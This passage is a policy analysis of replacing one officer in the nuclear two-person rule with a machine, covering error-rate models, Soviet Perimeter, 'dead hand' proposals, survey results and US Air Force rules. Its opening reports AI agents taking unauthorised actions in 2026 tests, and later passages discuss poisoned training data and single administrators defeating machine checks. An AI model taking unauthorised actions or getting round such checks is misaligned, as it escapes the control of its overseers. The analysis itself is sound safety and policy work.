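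During tests in 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, also took actions that nobody had authorized, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August. A device that can only report whether two codes match could not do this, but a language model with access to other systems might. Its safety would therefore depend on what those systems allow it to do as well as on how well it reasons.

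## Putting a machine in the second place: a test for each stage

There seems to be no published proposal to replace one officer in a launch crew with a machine. Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons, and Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports that neither speaker at a 2025 debate in Washington wanted that. Replacing one officer would be a smaller step, but it deserves its own test because a crew of one officer and one program might satisfy a rule that requires only a human in the loop.

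A machine could replace the second person without weakening the safeguard if it met five conditions:

1. It does every job that the person did.
2. It fails independently of the person who remains.
3. No one person controls it.
4. Engineers can test it on the cases that matter.
5. It does not make the remaining person check less.

The second person detects wrong acts, checks codes, withholds a needed action, questions suspicious orders and bears witness. A machine that does only one of these jobs leaves the other four to somebody working alone. The machine and the officer also need to fail independently, because shared errors soon account for most of a pair's failures. Anyone who can change the program without a colleague's consent can decide what the machine accepts, so an officer with that power could act alone. Good results on ordinary messages are weak evidence that the machine will catch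 forged ones, so testers need forgeries too. An officer may also stop checking if the machine is nearly always right.

Human partners don't fully meet these conditions either. Two officers share their training, and commanders can test them only on staged forgeries. A fair test therefore compares the machine with real officers, who sometimes nap, defer to each other and make the same mistakes.

### The conditions at each stage

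At the warning stage, a machine would replace one of the two analysts. It could sort satellite tracks all night without losing concentration. But it would usually read the same data as the other analyst, so a training tape or a faulty chip could mislead both. Engineers also have no data from a real attack to test it on.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) gives an example of how a machine's wording could affect the analyst. Suppose a program has learned to recognise a missile being fuelled. The analyst may look for more evidence if it reports "fueling", but if it reports "preparing to launch", he may accept a conclusion that the program had no basis for. Depp and Scharre also ask whether the United States should require two AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, just as it requires two kinds of sensor. That would help, but different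 models' errors overlap so much that a second model would probably add less than a second kind of sensor.

At the decision stage, the United States has no second place to fill, but a machine could still weaken the first, which is the president's. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that takes in sensor data and gives the president a confident recommendation. The president would still be in the loop, but would have no other information with which to judge the recommendation. Where a council decides, each member is there to contribute political judgement, and testers have no agreed right answers against which to measure a machine's.

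Authentication is the stage best suited to a machine. Paul Scharre, who once led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, distinguishes simple, repeatable tasks from decisions that may be different in a crisis. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), the transcript of the Washington debate, he gives the example of landing an aircraft, a simple task that pilots do the same way in war and in peace. Comparing codes is similar, and engineers can prove that a small program does it correctly.

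The machine would meet the condition on independence if its codes reached it by a different route from the officer's card, much as separate organisations supply the two checks on a submarine. The machine and the officer could also each hold half of the sequence. The officer would then have to keep checking, because the machine couldn't do his half for him. But the machine couldn't easily question why an order had come on a quiet day, so the officer would have to do that alone.

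At launch, the second officer mainly contributes the ability to refuse. A machine that turns its key whenever the code matches would only repeat the authentication check. It would stop an officer who had no valid order, but a coded lock already does that. For the machine to refuse in any other case, someone would have to write rules for when to refuse a valid order, and nobody has agreed on such rules for human officers.

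Taking both people out of an aircraft would make consent depend on a radio link. Depp and Scharre point out that in 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact with it. General Robin Rand, who then commanded the Air Force's bombers, said in 2016 that he wanted people aboard the B-21 on nuclear missions, but this was not official policy.

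For weapon access, a machine would have to recognise a wrong step on a warhead and stop it in time. Engineers could stage thousands of known mistakes on dummy weapons, so they could test the machine more thoroughly than they could test a warning system, but a saboteur would look for an act they hadn't staged. Lin suggests that AI could recognise authorised staff by patterns such as the way they walk, and could flag worrying information about people in the reliability programme for someone to review. Both uses would help to keep the wrong people out, but wouldn't detect what a technician did once he was inside.

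A camera may be a better witness than a colleague, who might cover for a friend, but only if no single person can erase the recording.

The table leaves out the condition on control because the answer is the same at every stage. A machine can meet this condition if every change to its program, codes or settings requires two people.

| Stage | Does every job? | Fails independently? | Testable on the cases that matter? | Does the person keep checking? | Result |
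|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | No. It is weak at judging whether an attack makes sense. | Only with its own sensors | No. There are no records of a real attack. | Doubtful | Use it to help analysts, not to replace one |
| Decision | No. The job is political judgement. | No. It would share the leader's information. | No. There are no agreed right answers. | Doubtful | No replacement |
| Authentication | Only the code comparison | Yes, if its codes come by a separate route | Yes | Yes, if each checks a different half | It could take over the comparison, but not the questioning of odd orders |
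| Launch | No. It can refuse only for reasons in its program. | No. It repeats the code check. | The key can be tested, but judgement about when to refuse cannot | Doubtful | Use it only as a lock |
| Weapon access | Only locking and witnessing | Mostly | Only for known wrong acts | Doubtful | It can guard a closed vault, but not watch work on an open weapon |

No stage passes on every count. Authentication comes close, but only if someone else takes over the jobs that the machine leaves undone.

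### How accurate the machine would have to be

A machine that falls short of these conditions could still do better than a human partner if it made far fewer mistakes. Extending the earlier calculation shows how much accuracy would help. In that calculation, which uses invented error rates, each officer wrongly accepts 1 invalid order in 100, and a tenth of these errors share a cause, so two officers both accept about 1 invalid order in 925.

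Now replace one officer with a machine that has a tenth of his error rate and wrongly accepts 1 invalid order in 1,000. If it and the remaining officer fail independently, the chance that both accept is:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

This is more than a hundred times better than two officers. But suppose that one corrupted input, or one administrator, can sometimes defeat both checks at once. If *s* is the share of invalid orders for which this happens, the joint rate becomes:

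*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.00001

This equals the human pair's rate when *s* is about 0.00107, or 1 in 930. If shared failures are more common than that, replacing the officer makes false acceptance more likely, even though the machine makes a tenth as many mistakes.

Making the machine more accurate hardly changes the result. If it never erred unless someone had corrupted it or its input, the break-even rate would still be about 1 in 925. The human pair's shared errors let through 1 invalid order in 1,000, so the new pair breaks even when its shared failures are about as frequent as theirs. Engineers would gain much more by removing a common way for both checks to fail than by removing the machine's last few errors.

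Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal *s*, because engineers normally measure error rates with honest inputs and an unaltered program. Even if the machine's rate of 1 in 1,000 included every shared failure, the officer might make all the same mistakes. The pair would then accept 1 invalid order in 1,000, which is barely better than 1 in 925.

The officer's willingness to disagree also matters. The middle row below uses the 8.3 per cent rate at which West Point cadets followed wrong advice.

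| When the machine wrongly accepts an order that the officer has rejected | Both accept, with no shared failures | Break-even rate of shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| He never gives in | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 930 |
| He gives in 8.3 per cent of the time | 1 in 10,850 | 1 in 1,010 |
| He always gives in | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12,300 |

An officer who sometimes gives in still leaves the new pair some room for shared failures. One who always gives in leaves almost none.

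Nobody can estimate *s* from public information. It also depends on where the invalid orders come from, because an accident may rarely defeat both checks, while an attacker who has found a way to defeat them will use it every time. Some attacks, such as a forged message with stolen codes, would work equally well against two officers, so they don't affect the comparison. It is affected by attacks that the machine makes possible, through its software, its updates and the people who maintain it.

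The danger would be greater if every launch centre ran the same program. A disloyal missile officer today needs help from his partner and a second crew, but an administrator who could alter the program everywhere could remove the machine's check in every centre at once. Requiring two administrators for every change would reduce this danger. But it would move the two-person rule from the launch centre to the software workshop, and the Air Force would still need pairs of people who could recognise each other's wrong acts.

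### Replacing, advising or blocking

A machine could work alongside two officers instead of replacing one. It could give advice they are free to ignore, or act as a lock that can block a launch but can't supply a missing consent. The table compares these designs with an ordinary crew, in numbers of orders out of 10,000. It assumes that a tenth of the officers' wrong acceptances share a cause and that all other errors are independent. Each officer wrongly refuses 2 per cent of valid orders, and the machine wrongly refuses 0.2 per cent.

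| Design | Invalid orders accepted | Invalid orders accepted if someone makes the machine accept everything | Valid orders refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two officers, no machine | 10.8 | 10.8 | 396 |
| One officer and a machine | 0.1 | 100 | 220 |
| Two officers and a machine that advises | Depends on how they use the advice | 10.8 or more | Depends on how they use the advice |
| Two officers and a machine that can only block | 0.01 | 10.8 | 415 |

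While it works, a machine in place of one officer reduces both kinds of error, which adding a third officer cannot do. But if someone takes control of the machine, only one officer is left to stop an invalid order, and the pair is about nine times worse than two officers.

A machine that can only block avoids this danger. An order goes through only if both officers and the machine accept it, so the chance of acceptance is the officers' chance multiplied by the machine's. For invalid orders, this is 0.00108 × 0.001, or about 1 in 900,000. For valid orders, it is 0.9604 × 0.998, or 0.9585, so the crew now refuses 4.15 per cent of them instead of 3.96. The machine can't let through any order that the officers have refused, whether it is valid or invalid.

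The extra refusals are few, at 19 valid orders in 10,000, compared with 192 for a third officer. They would do more harm if they happened at the same time. If one fault stopped the same blocking program in all five of a squadron's centres, nobody could vote, and the chance of a blocked launch would rise from about 1 in 84,000, the earlier figure for independent crews, to about 1 in 500. An airborne command post could make up for this only if it didn't run the same program. Letting the crews override the machine would also help, but its decision would then be only advice. The United States already accepts a similar risk with its coded locks.

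A blocking machine could still do harm if the officers relied on it. Suppose each officer began to accept 1 invalid order in 10, ten times as many as before, with a tenth of those errors still shared. They would then both accept about 1 invalid order in 55. The machine would hide this change as long as it worked, but an attacker who disabled its check would face a much weaker crew.

If any two of the three could launch, only about 5 valid orders in 10,000 would be blocked. But one officer and the machine could then launch over the other officer's objection. If someone made the machine accept every order, a mistake by either officer would be enough to launch on an invalid one, and about 1 in 53 invalid orders would get through.

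At the CSIS debate, Chris Andrews of the National Defense University suggested that an automated reminder to account for the weapons before take-off might have helped in some past accidents. Scharre, who opposes AI in nuclear decisions, agreed that simple checks of this kind could be useful. At Minot in 2007, a program that read the work schedule would have reported the missiles as empty, as the crews believed, but a device that checked the missiles themselves could have found the warheads. It could then have kept the aircraft on the ground without the power to launch anything.

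### The case for machines and the replies

The best argument for automation is human weakness. Officers get tired, trust their colleagues too readily and may panic under attack, as the captain of the submarine B-59 apparently did. A machine compares codes as accurately at the end of a shift as at the start, and it has no friends to protect or family for a kidnapper to threaten. It would also be better at stopping a lone traitor. At the invented rates above, a disloyal officer would get an invalid order past a human colleague 1 time in 100, and past the machine 1 time in 1,000.

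All of this is true of the machine, but not of the people who build and maintain it. They can collude, and a kidnapper can threaten their families. Automation therefore protects against treachery only if it is harder to corrupt the maintainers than to corrupt an officer. That may be achievable with a small, fixed program, because few people need access to it and the Air Force could keep it unchanged for years. It would be much harder with a language model that engineers update every few months.

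Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer, argued at the CSIS debate for using AI almost everywhere in nuclear command, except to release weapons automatically. She pointed out that it already helps to design the system's chips and process its missile-warning data. If machines worked out faster what was coming and where it would land, the president would have more time to think. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, takes a similar view in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He wants AI throughout the warning system and calls a general ban on it in nuclear command "profoundly wrong", but he would leave the decision to the president.

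Neither of them argues for putting a machine in the second officer's place. The main strength of Mineiro's approach is that it keeps people responsible for judgement. But when the moderator asked whether investigators could always trace who was responsible for the information behind a decision, she said they could not. This would weaken the second person's role as a witness, which depends on somebody being able to explain afterwards what happened.

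Scharre replied that AI might give the right answer 80 or 90 per cent of the time, which is good enough for many purposes but not for nuclear weapons. It has no data from a nuclear war to learn from, so it could seem reliable for years and then fail in the first real crisis. An enemy could also corrupt its training data and leave a weakness that testers wouldn't notice. Faster warnings wouldn't necessarily give a president more time, since he might spend the extra minutes wondering whether to trust them.

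These are strong objections to AI in the warning and decision stages. AI systems have improved since Scharre spoke in January 2025, but the lack of data remains. His points about data barely apply to a program that compares codes, because it doesn't learn from examples. An enemy could still tamper with that program, though engineers would have far less code to inspect.

Lin makes a different objection, that decisions about nuclear use call for wisdom, compassion and mercy, and that people who feel no horror at nuclear war are probably not the best people to make them. This is persuasive for presidents but less so for launch crews, whose training leaves little room for mercy. Fear can also push a person towards firing. But even a seldom-used power to refuse has some value. With a machine in each crew, two willing officers, instead of the four needed now, could launch a squadron's missiles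 from the ground.

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, treats human hesitation as part of what makes deterrence safe. In an article for the journal *Survival*, which the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI quotes at length, he cites the false alarms of 1960 and 1983. In 1960, he writes, the warning system put the probability of a Soviet attack at 99.9 per cent. He credits doubt and common sense, not procedure, with preventing a disaster.

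His examples come from the warning stage, where people had information besides the alarm. They give weaker support to the second launch officer's power to refuse, because an officer in a launch centre has only the order. Hesitation can also keep a valid order from being carried out. The examples do support keeping a person wherever someone can compare a warning with other facts.

### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

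The closest precedent for sharing a launch between people and a machine is Perimeter, the system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Most of what is public comes from later reporting. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. Depp and Scharre describe the steps that followed:

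1. The sensors detected an attack while the system was switched on.
2. The system waited a set time for a signal from senior commanders.
3. If no signal came, it bypassed the normal chain of command and passed the authority to launch to a fairly junior officer on duty.

The final step therefore still needed a person. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes three officers deep in a bunker who were to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and set off the remaining missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz mention only one official. Public accounts don't establish how many people had to agree, so Perimeter can't be counted as an example of a two-person rule.

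The machine took the place of the leaders' order, not of a crew member. An American crew authenticates an order that a person has given, while the officers in the bunker would have had authority because sensors had detected explosions and a communications link had gone silent. They could still refuse, but they would have had few ways to check whether the machine was right. A single accidental explosion near the headquarters might also produce both signs of attack by triggering the sensors and cutting the link.

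The system had a sensible purpose, since leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Depp and Scharre accept that argument in theory but think the system makes accidental nuclear war easier. Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that it had been improved.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American system with some of the same features in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and AI were leaving the president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. Their solution, which Field quotes, was an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". It would choose the response "based on its own assessment of the inbound threat".

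This comes close to the proposal that Lin says nobody has seriously made. His description is defensible because people would choose the responses in advance, but they would choose without knowing the circumstances, and a machine would decide when their choices applied. Unlike Perimeter, the American system wouldn't necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion, so it could act on false warnings like those that sensors and computers produced in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

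Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, told Field that the United States didn't need such a system, because the country could retaliate even after an attack. He also warned that automation bias might mean that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment". Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means somebody has already suffered a first one. That is true, but an automatic response would not stop missiles already in flight. It could save American lives only by deterring the attack, which submarines that can survive an attack also do.

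Lowther and McGiffin still supported the idea five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, where they cite China's growing arsenal, Russia's nuclear threats and North Korea's expansion. These developments make the problem of time look more serious, but they don't make it easier for a machine to recognise a false warning.

A dead hand would leave the second officer with little to do. If the machine sent its order to human crews, they would find the codes valid and turn their keys. If it controlled the missiles directly, there would be no crew. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists bypassing human "firebreaks" among the main nuclear risks of AI, and the second key is one of those firebreaks.

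### Whether automation makes threats more believable

A government might want to remove people because they can refuse. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, since the leader would probably back down, but a machine would not. Orlando opposes letting AI make launch decisions, but he concedes that certainty is a dead hand's main advantage and that an enemy who suspects automatic retaliation may be less willing to attack.

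Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with British participants. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Putin warns NATO not to use strike aircraft or missiles there. Participants first read a vague warning and then an explicit nuclear threat. In one version of the threat, Putin would decide whether to carry it out. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

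| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make them less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes. 20 per cent strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9 per cent without automation. |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Not significantly |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No. The estimates were 39.1 and 38.5 per cent. | Yes. Support for defying it was about 9 points lower. |

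The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, which may explain its weaker result. The members of Parliament are the more interesting group because they have more influence over policy. They thought nuclear use was about equally likely whether a person or a machine was in charge, but they were less willing to risk it with a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

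In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), written for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz say their surveys showed that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down. That is a fair summary of the first survey, but it leaves out that they found no effect on credibility among members of Parliament. They also stress that their results are no reason to build such a system. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points.

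The surveys probably overstate what a real government could gain, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was switched on. A real adversary would find this hard to confirm. Lin notes that inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it, and that a government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Russia could therefore claim to have automated its threat while keeping a person in charge, or it could remove the person and not be believed.

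## What military rules, law and international statements allow

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government has kept people in its launch procedure, so they rely on the rules it publishes and the promises it makes. Nearly all of these texts require a human somewhere in the procedure, but few specify how many. If the United States wanted to replace one of two human verifiers with a machine, the clearest obstacle would be an Air Force safety rule. Statutes and diplomatic statements have more political weight but barely address such a replacement.

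### The rules for missile crews

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), amended in December 2024, covers the Minuteman III. Under these rules, "two certified Missile Combat Crew officers must be on duty at the same time". Both must authenticate an execution order before they begin to unlock or launch a missile. These rules therefore forbid replacing either officer with a program, because only one officer would then be on duty.

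A more general rule requires at least two "authorized persons" during any operation with a nuclear weapon, both able to detect a wrong procedure. It also forbids the replacement, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. The rules apply in wartime too.

One officer may sometimes nap on duty, but both must be awake, for example, when the blast door is open, when the container of authentication codes is unlocked or, with a few exceptions, when a visitor is in the centre. The Air Force seems to let one officer keep watch alone only when there is little he could misuse.

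Other safeguards in the same document require a minimum number of launch centres rather than people. At least two centres must normally be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. A squadron with one officer and one program in every centre could meet that requirement.

A commander may deviate from a specific rule in an emergency but must report it as soon as practical. Even then, nobody may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. Permanently replacing half of every crew with machines could hardly count as an emergency, so it would require changing the rules. The U.S. Air Force can't change them alone, because it issues them at the direction of the defence secretary. Its safety review must also cover any change to hardware, software or procedures that might affect surety. The rules don't require Congress's approval.

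These rules also cover only the Minuteman missile. The Sentinel, which the Air Force is developing to replace it, will presumably need its own rules, and officials could then reconsider how many officers a crew needs.

The Air Force's rules on who may join a two-person team also imply that both members are human. Each needs certification under a programme that includes health records and drug tests, and in 2013 the Air Force referred to team members as "individuals". Nobody drafting these rules seems to have thought it necessary to exclude a machine. The services have to rewrite their rules anyway to reflect the 2024 surety standards, which would be a good opportunity to state that both members must be people.

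### What designers may build

The U.S. Air Force has one manual for the hardware of nuclear weapon systems and another for the software. The *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023) amended a few lines of the hardware manual, including the line most closely related to the two-person rule.

The manual's original text requires designers of land-based missile systems to "preclude transmission of the authorization or launch command signal by any one system operator". Equipment that let one officer launch with a program's help would break this rule if only people can be operators, but would comply if the program counts as a second operator. Reading "operator" to mean a person is more natural, because the manual also requires warnings that operators can see and hear.

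The memorandum changed "or" to "and". Read strictly, the new wording prohibits one operator from sending both signals but not from sending only one. The change may just be careless editing, since the Air Force gave no reason for it. The memorandum was due to lapse after a year unless the Air Force incorporated it into the manual sooner.

Under U.S. Air Force rules, aircraft with more than one crew member must have separate consent controls that require the "independent action of individual aircrew members". A program is not an aircrew member, so this also forbids replacing one of the two people with one. But if one person is to fly such an aircraft in combat, the design must allow a bypass that lets a single person consent. The bypass must be set before take-off, and the design must prevent anyone from activating it in flight.

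The design rules therefore don't let a program give the second crew member's consent, but they let the Air Force leave the seat empty. This could matter for the B-21 bomber if the Air Force ever wanted to fly it with one person. Bombers have their own safety rules, which may be stricter.

The manual requires human intent before a weapon can be pre-armed, and one person can supply that intent. It also bars any system other than the launch controls from authorising or starting a missile launch. This would rule out a separate "dead hand" that fired the missiles by itself. It would less clearly rule out a program built into the launch controls as the second verifier.

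A machine acting as the second person might also have to meet a numerical standard that no officer has to meet. Designers must keep the chance that equipment faults cause an accidental programmed launch below one in a trillion per missile over the system's lifetime. Engineers can't establish such a low figure by testing, so they have to calculate it by multiplying the failure rates of the parts, which works only if the parts fail independently.

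Another requirement has the same difficulty. Before an authorised nuclear action begins, the design must ensure that "no two independent human errors or unauthorized acts" can lead to a launch, which is stricter than the usual idea of a two-person rule. But two officers who believe the same false message have not made independent errors, so the requirement doesn't clearly cover the failure that matters most for a pair.

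### What the software rules exclude

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) covers any software that handles "critical signals", the commands that prepare a weapon for use, launch it or make it safe again. It would therefore probably apply to a program whose agreement was needed for a launch.

The manual requires every critical signal that prepares or launches a weapon to begin with the action of an authorised human. The software must also receive "two distinct human affirmations" before it issues the final, irreversible signal, which it may then send automatically. The manual refers to "the human operator" in the singular and accepts pre-arming followed by launch as two affirmations. One person could apparently take both steps, much as one operator presses a button twice at a missile-warning site, so this isn't a two-person rule.

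The software manual therefore doesn't forbid replacing one of two people. It would, however, exclude most kinds of AI from the job:

- Reviewers should evaluate the source code itself, which should be "intelligible and easily audited". Nobody can read the numbers in a trained classifier or a language model in this way.
- Software must not be able to change its own instructions. The manual counts parameters and data files as software, so this probably rules out a program that goes on learning in use.
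- Developers may use commercial or open-source software only if they have the source code and have reviewed it fully, with an exception for certain operating systems.
- The components that directly start or pass on a critical signal must have no other purpose, whereas a language model is useful because it can do many things.

A small program that only compares codes could meet all of these requirements. For the most demanding reviews, the U.S. Air Force also requires a separate organisation, with its own management, money and technical staff, to look for sabotage in the code. Reviewers must keep unforgeable records of changes. These measures would help prevent any one person from controlling the machine.

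The rules give machines much more freedom to stop a launch than to enable one. One human action must be enough to withdraw consent, and if the software detects certain failures, it must try to make the weapon safe without waiting for a person. A machine that can only block a launch therefore fits the existing rules far better than one that supplies a missing consent. Under the rules, designers should also avoid a system that pre-arms a weapon unless somebody intervenes, so having a person merely supervise would not be enough.

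These requirements may change. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) describes staff revising the software manual in June 2025. The Air Force expected to publish the new version that year, but its publications site still carried the 2022 text in July 2026. A new edition could be the first to address trained models directly.

### How officials approve an exception

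An office that can't meet a design requirement may ask for a deviation. The hardware manual defines this as a specific departure from the rules, requested for "operational necessity based on strategic and compelling reasons". Saving the cost of an officer would not obviously qualify, but a severe shortage of officers might.

The U.S. Air Force requires a calculation of the risk when an office proposes to reduce a danger by some means other than the one in the design rules:

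1. Analysts estimate the chance that the system will cause a nuclear accident over its lifetime, on a scale from one in ten to one in a trillion.
2. They rate how bad the accident would be, from damage to a weapon up to a full nuclear detonation.
3. They combine the two in a table that gives a risk level. The usual levels run from "low" to "high", and the Air Force has added "very high", "extreme" and "existential" for nuclear weapons.
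4. The office must show that the total risk is no worse than "high".

Risks up to "high" can be accepted through the major command responsible for the weapons, and greater risks through the Air Force's nuclear surety group and the office of the defence secretary. The design manuals therefore do not absolutely rule out a machine verifier.

The result would depend heavily on how often the analysts assumed the machine and the officer would fail together. A cautious reviewer would ask for evidence about such failures before accepting any figure.

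A deviation from a design manual would not remove the separate requirement for two certified officers on duty, which officials would also have to change.

### American policy and law

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop", which presumably applies to authenticating an order and turning a key. But it doesn't forbid replacing one of the two officers with a program, because the remaining officer would still be a human in the loop.

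Section 1638 of the U.S. Congress's annual defence act, the *FY2025 NDAA*, is more detailed. It sets a U.S. policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The policy applies to how the weapons work and to how crews validate messages from their commanders. It also covers the principle that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision.

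The plural "actions" doesn't settle the matter, because one officer can take several. The wording about safeguards is more useful, because the two-person rule is a nuclear safeguard. A machine that weakened it would go against the policy, but one that protected the weapons equally well would not. Launch crews validate communications when they authenticate an order, so the policy covers the task a machine could most plausibly take over. On this reading, officials would have to show that the machine met something like the five conditions for a replacement.

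The provision doesn't say how to judge whether AI compromises the safeguards, or who should judge it. It also doesn't forbid spending, create a penalty or require a report to Congress. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop it, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision ensures final authorisation remains "firmly under human control". But Congress wrote only that AI "should not" compromise the safeguards, which is a weaker commitment. Encode is right that the policy leaves room for AI in early warning and communications, where Congress saw opportunities to improve security.

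A bill that Senator Markey and Representative Lieu introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on an autonomous weapons system that launched a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control". The bill, which was separate from their bill on first use, was aimed at machines that act alone. Requiring an officer to turn a key before a launch would probably have counted as meaningful control, so the bill would have allowed a crew of one officer and one program.

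### What governments have promised one another

President Biden and President Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders. It covers the decision, which the president makes alone in the United States, but not the crews who carry it out. Both governments could therefore replace the second person in every launch crew with a machine without contradicting the statement.

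The American act concerns how people execute a president's order, while the statement Biden and Xi agreed in Lima concerns who decides to give one. A machine could launch missiles on a president's command without contradicting the Lima statement, though this would go against the policy in the act. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) merges the two commitments by describing the act's requirement for human action as something Biden and Xi had agreed.

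The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 in December 2025. Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site, reports that the resolution calls for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems and opposes letting AI start a strike on its own. If "exclusive" is a fair summary, the resolution might forbid requiring a machine's agreement for a launch, because the machine would share control with the officer. But a coded lock shares control in the same sense, and the Assembly presumably did not mean to ban those. A government could reasonably argue that people keep control as long as no machine can launch without them.

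According to the same report, no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, and these states objected that its vague language could restrict military development. The language is vague, but they might have liked more precise wording even less. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states.

The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have also discussed the subject in private. According to Pravda.Ru, the Arms Control Association reported that their talks cover strategic stability and the risks of AI, and exclude other countries. The association's magazine also reported on consultations among the nuclear-weapon states in November 2026. Private talks can help governments speak frankly, but outsiders can't hold them to a commitment they don't publish.

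Pravda.Ru also cites a South China Morning Post report of talks between the United States, China and Russia around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. The three were reportedly seeking an agreement to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use. This account is second-hand and describes discussions but no result. Such an agreement would usefully add Russia to the Lima promise, but it would still not cover launch crews.

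These texts also differ in how firmly they bind a government and in how easily someone could change them.

| Text | Would it forbid replacing one of two people? | Force, and how it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for missile crews | Yes | Mandatory. The Air Force needs the Pentagon's agreement to change them. |
| Rules on two-person teams | Yes, by implication | Mandatory for Air Force units |
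| Hardware design manual | Yes, if an "operator" must be a person | Mandatory, but officials can grant a deviation |
| Software design manual | No, though it excludes most AI | Mandatory, but officials can grant a deviation |
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | No | One administration's policy, which a later president can drop |
| Section 1638 of the defence act | Only if the machine weakened a safeguard | A statement of policy in law, which only Congress can repeal |
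| Markey and Lieu's 2023 bill | Probably not | Not law |
| US-China statement of 2024 | No | A political promise |
| Resolution 80/23 | Unclear | Not binding |

The strictest rules are the least known, and officials could change them with little public debate. Congress could make them harder to change by writing the requirement for two certified officers into law. This would reduce flexibility for future missiles, and people whose priority is that a valid launch order always be carried out might object to fixing crew sizes by statute. But the rule already applies to the current force, so the law need not make a valid launch any harder than it is now.

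### Checking the promises

Satellite images can be used to count missile silos and bombers, but not to see what an underground computer is doing. To verify a promise of human control, inspectors would need to examine the software that runs a country's nuclear command, which is among its most closely guarded secrets, and examine it again after every update. A demonstration with a full crew would prove only that people could operate the system that day.

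A promise to keep two people would be somewhat easier to check than a promise of human control in general. Visitors could count the officers in a launch centre and see whether the two controls were too far apart for one person to reach both. They couldn't tell whether both controls were connected to anything, or whether a hidden bypass let one officer act alone. American design rules openly provide for a bypass on some aircraft, so a government might have one without intending to break its promise.

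Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards". That seems right, because a government can comply with the principle in many ways, some much safer than others. Pravda.Ru lists several technical proposals that would make the principle more concrete.

One safeguard is to physically disconnect launch systems from any network that runs analytical AI. This would stop a faulty or hijacked program from sending a launch command directly, but it would not stop a president or an officer from acting on the program's bad advice.

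Another is to pass intelligence to command centres only through "data diodes", devices that let information flow in one direction, with a human operator at the connection. A diode could stop an intruder in the command centre's network from reaching the sensors. But it would also let false data through, so the operator would still need another source to check the data against.

The proposals also include analogue fuses and mechanical authentication with two keys. The two-key proposal comes closest to the two-person rule, and an inspector can understand a mechanical lock by looking at it. But if an agreement required two keys and not two people, a government could give one key to an officer and have a motor turn the other.

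Negotiators could avoid this by copying the wording of the American missile rules and requiring two certified officers to authenticate every order. The United States would not have to change anything in its missile force to comply. Russia and China publish so little about their crews that outsiders cannot tell whether those countries would have to make changes.
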